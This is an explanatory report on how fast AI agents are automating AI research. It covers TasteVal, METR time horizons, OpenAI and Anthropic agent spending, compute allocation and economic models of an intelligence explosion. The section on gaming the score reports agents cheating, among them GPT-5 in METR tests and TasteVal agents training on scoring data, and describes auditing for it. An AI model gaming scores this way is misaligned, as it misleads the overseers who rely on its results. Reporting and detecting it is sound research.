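Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

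### How TasteVal measures efficiency

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much GPU time two researchers need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours.

The expert and the model rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of their final scores. The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach that score divided by the time the model took. If the expert finishes behind after 40 hours, and the model passed the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes behind after 40 hours, and the expert passed the model's final score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn run each model six times per task and take the geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 and 0.25 average to 1.

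Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results vary enormously between tasks, and Opus 5.5 attempted only seven of the eight, refusing one. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly salary.

The human baseline is demanding because the comparison uses the best expert on each task but averages the model's runs. However, the calculation counts all 40 hours for the weaker attempt, even if it stopped improving earlier. If an expert and a model both reached the same score after 20 hours, and only the model improved after that, the multiplier would be 2. This rule is defensible because the expert had another 20 hours to improve, but a multiplier of 2 doesn't necessarily mean that the model worked twice as fast from the start.

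The figure for Opus 5.5 also seems to be indirect. In a direct comparison, a model gets no credit for exceeding the expert's final score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and convert the result using Opus 5's multiplier against the experts.

The efficiency multiplier of leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores, measured relative to a naive solution, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. At the current rates, models would become 16 times as efficient in a year, but their final scores would be only about 1.8 times as high. Both trends are possible if progress slows during an attempt, because a slightly better score can then take many more hours to reach.

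### What the models and experts tried

Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 sort 540 of the models' official submissions by originality, and they also classified the experts' submissions.

| Class | What the submission does | Share of experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with new settings | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published components in a new way | 72% |
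| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one published component | 8% |
| Invented | Includes a component that is not in the literature | 0% |

None of the models' submissions counted as a new invention, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. In runs with less than half the experts' efficiency, the models mostly tuned existing recipes, while in better runs they mostly combined published components. The experts didn't invent anything either, so this isn't evidence of a weakness specific to AI. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little to develop a new method, or the tasks may not need one.

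The best experts were more careful than Claude Fable 5.1 to check whether a gain was due to luck. They measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Models are getting better at predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given a description of each. The best models were about halfway between the accuracy of always guessing that the score would stay the same and the highest accuracy that random noise allows. This should save GPU time, because researchers don't need to run an experiment if they can predict its result.

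Agents cost much less than human researchers, so spending more on them to improve their results could still be worthwhile. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 think longer between experiments, its total cost rose by 53% and its estimated efficiency rose by 38%, though the confidence interval for the efficiency gain includes zero.

### METR's time horizons

METR expresses a model's ability in human working time. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success. One can write such a curve as

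p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model reliably finishes 27 hours of work. If b were 1, the model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about seven hours, and 96% of one-hour tasks. These success rates are often too low for work that nobody checks.

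*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November. Time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

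METR needed harder tasks because its old ones were becoming too easy for the best models. Its January 2026 set had 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, also warned that the human times for long tasks were more often guessed than measured.

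The growth trend in METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, treating the times people took on tasks as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The results don't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, those tasks would take a typical person longer than its figures suggest, and horizons would be growing faster.

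Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters more for the early part of METR's trend, since the leading models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

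### How much of AI development has a score

Suppose half the time it takes to develop a new model goes to scored work, and agents do that half 2.3 times as fast. The whole project would go

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2.3) ≈ 1.4 times as fast.

Even if agents did the scored half of the work instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, assuming the work stays divided in the same way. But a company could raise the scored share by putting more effort into the kinds of improvement that agents are good at.

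The real share is hard to estimate because most projects mix both kinds of work. Someone has to decide what to improve, choose how to measure it and work out whether a gain on a small model will carry over to a large one. TasteVal's tasks come with most of this already done. They also run on a single GPU, while companies run many experiments in parallel. Halving the time needed on one GPU doesn't mean that half as many GPUs would be enough, because a long run gives a researcher more chances to learn from each result.

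Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks to test how much seeing it helps the models. The models knew that a score existed but not how it worked, so they had to build their own tests. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with human experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts had seen the score. Still, both multipliers fell by similar proportions, which suggests that measured efficiency depends heavily on having a clear target.

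Choosing between projects is harder to test because nobody knows the right answer in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore compares models' choices with the opinions of experienced researchers on which proposal is better in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while people agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. A model could also disagree with the researchers and be right, since an unusual proposal that people dislike could still turn out well.

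METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its own researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

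Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work tasks at Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the top two models on its index of AI capabilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The extrapolated horizons are estimates from a general capability index, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Naam attributes part of the gap to benchmarks that favour tasks a program can mark.

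Training may widen this gap. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics. Answers in both fields are much easier to grade automatically, and so to train on, than the choice of a research direction.

Measuring a whole company's progress would remove the need to guess what share of the work is scored. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. But that estimate also relies on an index of benchmark results, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

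The length of a test also affects the results. In *Infrathon* (2026), agents tried to speed up the software that AI models run on, within a fixed budget of GPU-hours. OpenAI's Astra led after a quarter of the budget, but a Claude model had overtaken it by the halfway point. One long attempt beat several short ones of the same total length in 9 of 12 comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems. Agents evidently benefit from longer attempts, but a 40-hour test may not predict which agent would do best over several weeks.

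### When agents can game the score

An agent that works towards a score may find ways to raise it without improving the underlying system. When METR tested GPT-5, it found many cases of cheating (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The most common violation in TasteVal, accounting for a third of the invalid submissions, was training on the data used for the visible scores.

TasteVal's final results for the leading models seem mostly free of cheating. An auditor built on Claude Opus 5.5 read every run's records and flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5. People confirmed each submission that the auditor flagged, but this wouldn't catch cheating that the auditor missed. Jaffe and Sherburn credit the low rates of cheating partly to their careful design of the tasks and prompts, so a company with less carefully designed tests might see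 more.

Scores can also mislead when nobody cheats. If an agent tries 100 changes that have no real effect, the best will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average by luck alone. The agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval deliberately exploited this by repeating runs. In *AutoScientists*, the agents checked their work against the same data throughout the search, so some of the measured gain may come from fitting quirks in that data.

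A company can catch many of these false gains by rerunning the winning change with new random seeds and testing it on data the agent had no access to. This is easy for the NanoGPT speedrun, where anyone with the same hardware can time the run again. Checking whether a change to a small model will also improve a large one takes far more compute, because the company has to train the large model.

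## What AI companies spend on research agents and computing

Researchers inside AI companies can use far more computing power than TasteVal's single GPU provides. OpenAI has published two reports with figures on how much its own staff use. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, covers the period up to mid-August. A second report with the same main title, published on November 18, gives figures for October.

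In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, valued at API prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

By October, median spending had reached $2,400 a day, up 62% from September, and the 90th percentile had reached $23,000, up 105%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day.

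The $23,000 figure is the 90th percentile, so about one OpenAI researcher in ten used at least that much, while half used $2,400 or less. The headline and summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) can mislead because they attribute the figure to "top researchers" and describe spending of "up to" that amount, though it is not a maximum. Fortune (2026) attributes the similar gap in usage in August to a few people who are comfortable running many agents, while most use them more sparingly.

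OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so a low figure may belong to someone whose job involves little coding.

### What the daily figures come to in a year

The table converts the daily figures to yearly totals. It shows two versions because it is not entirely clear from OpenAI's reports whether a "day" means a working day or a calendar day.

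| Researcher | Per day | Over 250 working days | Over 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, mid-August | $600 | $150,000 | $219,000 |
| 90th percentile, mid-August | $7,000 | $1.75 million | $2.6 million |
| Median, October | $2,400 | $600,000 | $876,000 |
| 90th percentile, October | $23,000 | $5.75 million | $8.4 million |

These figures are annualized rates. Usage was much lower at the start of 2026, so probably very few people will reach such totals for the year.

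The average researcher must use more than the median one, because the heaviest users raise the average. In October, a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day and the next 40% used at least $2,400. Even if the other half used nothing, the average would be

0.1 × $23,000 + 0.4 × $2,400 = $3,260 a day.

Dividing this by 5.7 agent-workdays gives at least $570 for eight hours of one agent's time, or about $70 an hour. A person paid $100 an hour costs $800 a day, so the average OpenAI researcher was using agents worth at least four times that, at API prices.

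### Why the API price isn't the cost

OpenAI doesn't pay the API price to use its own models, and that price has to cover more than the computing behind each token. Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the difference. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is 55 cents for each dollar of revenue. If the expense covers all of Anthropic's computing, it includes research, so serving customers must have cost less than 55 cents per dollar of revenue.

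OpenAI's margins may differ from Anthropic's, but if they are similar, $23,000 of agent use would cost less than about $12,600 in computing. The real cost could be much lower, because part of Anthropic's revenue comes from discounted subscriptions.

The price also depends on how fast the tokens arrive. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, ran 100 copies of Codex for 30 days with a team of three. The agents reviewed code changes, looked for security holes and wrote fixes. This cost $1.3 million at API prices, which OpenAI covered, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* adds that the agents processed 603 billion tokens and that turning off a faster mode would have cut the bill to about $300,000.

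The same work could therefore count as $14,400 per person per day or as $3,300. Spending can also rise without a similar rise in work done. OpenAI lists several possible causes for the increase between September and October, including more activity, a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the agents behave.

The API price is still a useful measure of the revenue OpenAI gives up when it runs research agents. Axios reported in April 2026, in *AI's compute wars*, that demand for computing exceeded what the industry was buying. When chips are scarce, a chip that runs a research agent can't serve a paying customer, and the lost revenue may be close to the API price.

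### What the agents accomplished

OpenAI estimates how long each task would have taken a person and how often agents finished it without help.

| Estimated human time | Finished without help, March | Finished without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between March and October, researchers also learned which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI acknowledges that this may explain some of the improvement.

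The October rates are much lower than METR's 27-hour time horizon for the best public models might suggest. A researcher's request is probably vaguer than a test task, which has to state everything the model needs to know, and it probably depends more on the company's own code. The two measures also treat partial success differently, because OpenAI's table doesn't count a task that an agent finishes after one correction. The September report says that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

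The results vary even more by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. Some of the other 75% may have succeeded with human help, though TechRadar's summary describes them as failures.

The agents are least reliable at work on serving code, which helps determine how many tokens a company gets from each chip. Improving that code could make agents cheaper to run.

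The September report also classified agents' tokens by type of work. In January, most were used to write research and infrastructure code. By August, agents were writing more code but also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring. High-level planning still accounted for a minimal share of tokens. One internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help had become quieter, and one team had stopped holding help sessions because attendance had fallen.

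Researchers also ran more experiments. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025, so not all of the increase can be attributed to the agents.

In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a quick change between two models, though the evidence for it is the memory of the people involved.

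OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. This suggests that they value the agents highly and were more willing to lose colleagues than compute, though the question was hypothetical.

### The "research intern" and the 2028 goal

In autumn 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to have an AI system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and one that could do more advanced AI research by March 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set both targets that autumn.

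OpenAI now says it has reached the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People choose the tasks, and the definition sets no minimum success rate. An agent that finishes 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and more with help, can therefore meet the definition while failing often on longer tasks.

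OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it is making strong progress, but that the overall pace of AI research will probably rise more slowly than its measures of agent use, code and experiments. One reason is that as agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Another is the supply of compute, which OpenAI says may limit research more as other bottlenecks ease.

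### Anthropic's figures

In June, Anthropic had published similar evidence in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and doesn't measure their quality. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

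The Rundown AI reports that, by a later Anthropic measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this figure.

The June report gives one of the few costs for a complete project. In the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher experiment, the agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. That is about $22.50 an hour, less than a third of the minimum calculated above for OpenAI's agents. The two figures may not include the same expenses, and prices and models changed between April and October.

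Two people had worked on the problem for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while the agents closed 97%. At $100 an hour, the two people's time would have cost about $8,000, roughly half what the agents cost. But the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

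Anthropic also has each new model speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic's test has a fixed goal and automatic checks, while code for a real product has to work with many other systems and its faults may only appear later. This may explain why these results look so much better than the 25% success rate for serving code at OpenAI.

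Anthropic concludes that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time but still use compute. If so, a company's computing budget increasingly limits how much research it can do.

### How long the growth can last

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimated the growth rate from the September figures using a breakpoint fit, which allows for a point at which growth speeds up or slows down. The monthly doubling describes only the recent part of the trend.

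The November figures roughly agree. The median quadrupled from $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, doubling about once a month. But it grew 62% between September and October, which implies a doubling time of about six weeks, so its growth may have begun to slow. The 90th percentile was still doubling every month.

Usage can't keep doubling every month for long. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply it by 4,096 and bring the median researcher's usage to nearly $10 million a day. Hardware supply is growing much more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. If OpenAI's researchers want their usage to grow faster than that, they have to take chips from other uses or get more work out of each one.

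### Where a company's compute goes

AI companies use their chips mainly to run models for customers, train the models they will release, and do research, which includes experiments and the agents that run them. The leading companies don't regularly publish how they divide their compute among these three uses.

In the best public estimate, Epoch AI concluded from press reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving customers. OpenAI had far fewer customers then, and its researchers barely used agents, so the split has probably changed.

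Epoch AI estimated spending up to 2025 at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. It divided their costs into research compute, other compute, staff and other expenses, but could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs. According to a summary of the results by Awesome Capital (2026), compute accounted for between 57% and 70% of total spending at the three companies. At Z.ai, research and training compute alone made up 58%. Anthropic spent an estimated $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion on compute, but these figures are based on the company's own projections from December 2025.

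Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest that customers now use a larger share of its compute. In 2025, the company expected revenue of about $4.5 billion, well below what it spent on compute. Unless it was selling its models at a heavy loss, a large part of that compute must have gone to research and training. In the first half of 2026, revenue was almost twice the compute bill. Higher profit margins could explain part of the change, but serving that many more customers must also have taken many more chips.

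*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and let an independent auditor verify it. Its hypothetical disclosure includes 64% of compute for research on making models more capable, 19% for customers and 7% for idle chips. These figures are not estimates for a real company.

An incident at OpenAI gives some evidence of how easily a company can move compute between uses. In August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities and restricted it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

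These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the GPUs in that work, and that total GPU use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers had other uses ready for almost all the chips that became free. Restricting one model therefore barely reduced the company's demand for compute, at least over a week.

### How much a final training run needs

The most recent evidence on training comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. He adds that public estimates had typically been too high.

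backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that an Anthropic employee later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A reply by Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guesses that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more.

To turn 10²⁶ operations into money, one can start from the H100 chip, which performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used in training. Suppose a training run achieves 40% of that. The run then takes

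10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, this would cost about $140 million, and at Amazon's list price of $6.88 about $480 million. About 32,000 H100s could finish it in three months. Newer chips would do it with fewer.

That is a small part of what Anthropic spends. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI. At the $2 rate, that would pay for about 70 training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic released only a handful of models in that quarter, so nearly all the money must have gone to other things, even if a few of the runs were ten times as large.

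Kaplan also says that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. But researchers need compute to find and test those algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may need hundreds of experiments to discover a training method that makes the final run cheaper, so the experiments can easily cost more than the run.

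backslashN considers the low figure bad news for international agreements that would monitor only the largest computing clusters. If 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a frontier model, a company that knew the methods could do it on a cluster too small for such an agreement to cover.

Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Pachocki that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's loss after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it is more informative than a count of operations. But it doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at coding and science.

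### Data-centre spending

Axios reported in April that the large cloud companies, which build most of the data centres, were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026. Epoch AI describes worldwide AI capital spending as already approaching $1 trillion a year. Part of this money pays for land, power and buildings that will come into use later, so these figures don't measure the computing available now.

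Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the companies that develop the leading models. It estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Still, the developers' own compute spending is large and growing quickly. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's third-quarter spending amounts to an annual rate of almost $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold each year and OpenAI's about threefold.

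Both companies plan to spend far more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the company's October filing for its stock market listing, which also reveals plans for its own data centres. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two totals presumably count different agreements, and neither is a yearly budget. Both are several times the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand, so the company is relying on future revenue or new investors. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth.

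Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep buying compute for research, even when customers would pay to use the same chips.

### Could research papers drive the demand for chips?

FARS spent $1,120 on each paper. At that rate, 100,000 machine-written papers would cost $112 million. The table compares this amount with a year of spending on AI infrastructure.

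| Yearly spending | Amount | Share that 100,000 papers would take | Time in which this much is spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies' AI investment, 2026 | About $700 billion | 0.016% | 1.4 hours |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 commitment | About $50 billion | 0.22% | 20 hours |
| Anthropic's compute, at the rate of the third quarter | About $40 billion | 0.28% | 1 day |

The first row compares cloud companies' spending on chips that last for years with FARS's costs for only the hours it used. The other two rows are fairer comparisons and support the same conclusion.

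Counting chips leads to a similar estimate. FARS used at most 402 GPU-hours per paper, so 100,000 papers would take up to about 40 million GPU-hours. If its processors were about as fast as H100s, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could run all the experiments in one day. The tokens would require some additional computing.

Most of those papers might be worthless, but even 100,000 better ones would cost little compared with the cloud companies' investment. By the stricter estimate, it costs $53,200 to produce each FARS paper whose average score reaches the acceptance mark, so 100,000 of them would cost $5.3 billion. That is about a tenth of OpenAI's compute budget, but less than 1% of the cloud companies' investment. At $1,120 per paper, spending would reach 10% of that investment only if the world produced more than 60 million papers a year.

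Agents that help with AI development are a larger source of demand. At October's rate, 20 OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile would use $115 million of agent time in a year, slightly more than the 100,000 papers would cost. If the research organisation has 1,000 people, their average use of at least $3,260 each per working day would come to at least $815 million a year at API prices, or about 1.6% of the $50 billion. The real average could be several times higher if a few people use very large amounts, but the computing costs OpenAI less than the API price.

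So research agents were probably still a small part of OpenAI's computing in October. But six more monthly doublings would bring that $815 million to about $52 billion, more than the company's compute budget for 2026. Either growth in agent use will slow within months, or agents will become one of the main reasons to buy chips.

Experiments can already use compute on that scale. A FARS paper uses 402 GPU-hours, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute in a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Researchers at a leading company often need much larger experiments to test a method at full scale. If each of the 100,000 papers included one experiment that used a hundredth of that training run's compute, the GPUs would cost about $1.4 million per paper at $2 an hour. The total would be about $140 billion, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spend on compute in a year.

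## Economic models of how far automated research could speed up AI development

OpenAI expects the pace of its research to rise more slowly than its use of agents, and simple arithmetic shows why that is likely. Economists have added compute to the calculation, and then the possibility that better AI will in turn do better research. Each addition makes the answer depend more on numbers that nobody has measured well.

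### Speeding up part of the work

The earlier calculation, in which agents sped up the scored half of AI development, has a general form. If a share s of research time goes to tasks that AI can do k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the gain is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times.

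Even if AI did 80% of a project's work instantly, the project would go only five times as fast. Speeding up 90% of the work tenfold would make the project 5.3 times as fast.

The formula assumes that researchers keep the same mix of tasks, but in practice they do more of whatever becomes faster. An engineer who can get code in minutes will try ideas that weren't worth a day of programming, and those ideas are probably less valuable on average than the ones they would have tried anyway. The amount of code written or the number of experiments run can therefore grow much faster than progress.

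The same arithmetic applies to the software itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. Progress is fast at first, then stalls when the other part accounts for nearly all the cost. Some parts also have a natural limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its efficiency.

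However, the share of research tasks that AI does, s, can rise as AI improves. If AI does its share almost instantly, research speeds up by a factor of about 1/(1 − s), so halving the share that only people can do doubles the speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that each 1% improvement in technology raises the research AI does per unit of compute by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%. The second effect can keep progress going after the first has hit a bottleneck. The model leaves out experimental compute, which is the most disputed bottleneck.

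### Adding compute

A standard way to include compute is to write research output Y as

Y = [aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ]^(1/r).

K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and r sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution,

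σ = 1/(1 − r).

If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Compute and labour are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = Kᵃ L^(1−a).

The table shows what happens to output when compute stays fixed at 1 and labour increases from 1, with a = 0.5.

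| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and a thousandfold increase in labour gives 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and the same increase gives (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266.

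The row for 0.8 shows that extra labour can still raise output when labour and compute are complements, a term people often treat as if it meant that extra labour is useless. Compute does eventually limit research in this case, but output can rise up to sixteenfold first.

### When better software does the research

So far, labour has come from outside the model. If AI does the research, better software supplies more labour, and the labour then improves the software. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much compute to reach the same capability. A common equation for its growth is

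dA/dt = θ A^φ Y^λ.

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A improves, Y is the research effort from the previous formula, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for waste when many researchers work in parallel. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new discoveries. Dividing dA/dt by A gives the growth rate, θ A^(φ−1) Y^λ. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises unless research effort grows. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.

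Now suppose AI can replace human researchers completely and the number of chips stays fixed. The number of AI researchers those chips can run is proportional to A. If experiments needed no compute, research effort would be proportional to A as well, and the growth rate of A would be proportional to

A^φ × A^λ / A = A^(φ+λ−1).

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, which means φ + λ > 1. When φ is below 1, this is equivalent to λ/(1 − φ) > 1. That ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. If each doubling of effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency, growth accelerates even though ideas become harder to find.

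With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, for example, each doubling of A would take 13% less time than the one before. If the first took six months, A would reach infinity in just under four years. No real quantity can do that, so the model must stop being accurate before then. If φ were 0.2 instead, each doubling would take 7% longer than the last.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the condition when experiments do need compute:

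| Compute and labour | Condition for explosive growth with fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ > 1) | φ + λ > 1 |
| In between (σ = 1) | φ + (1 − a)λ > 1 |
| Complements (σ < 1) | φ > 1 |

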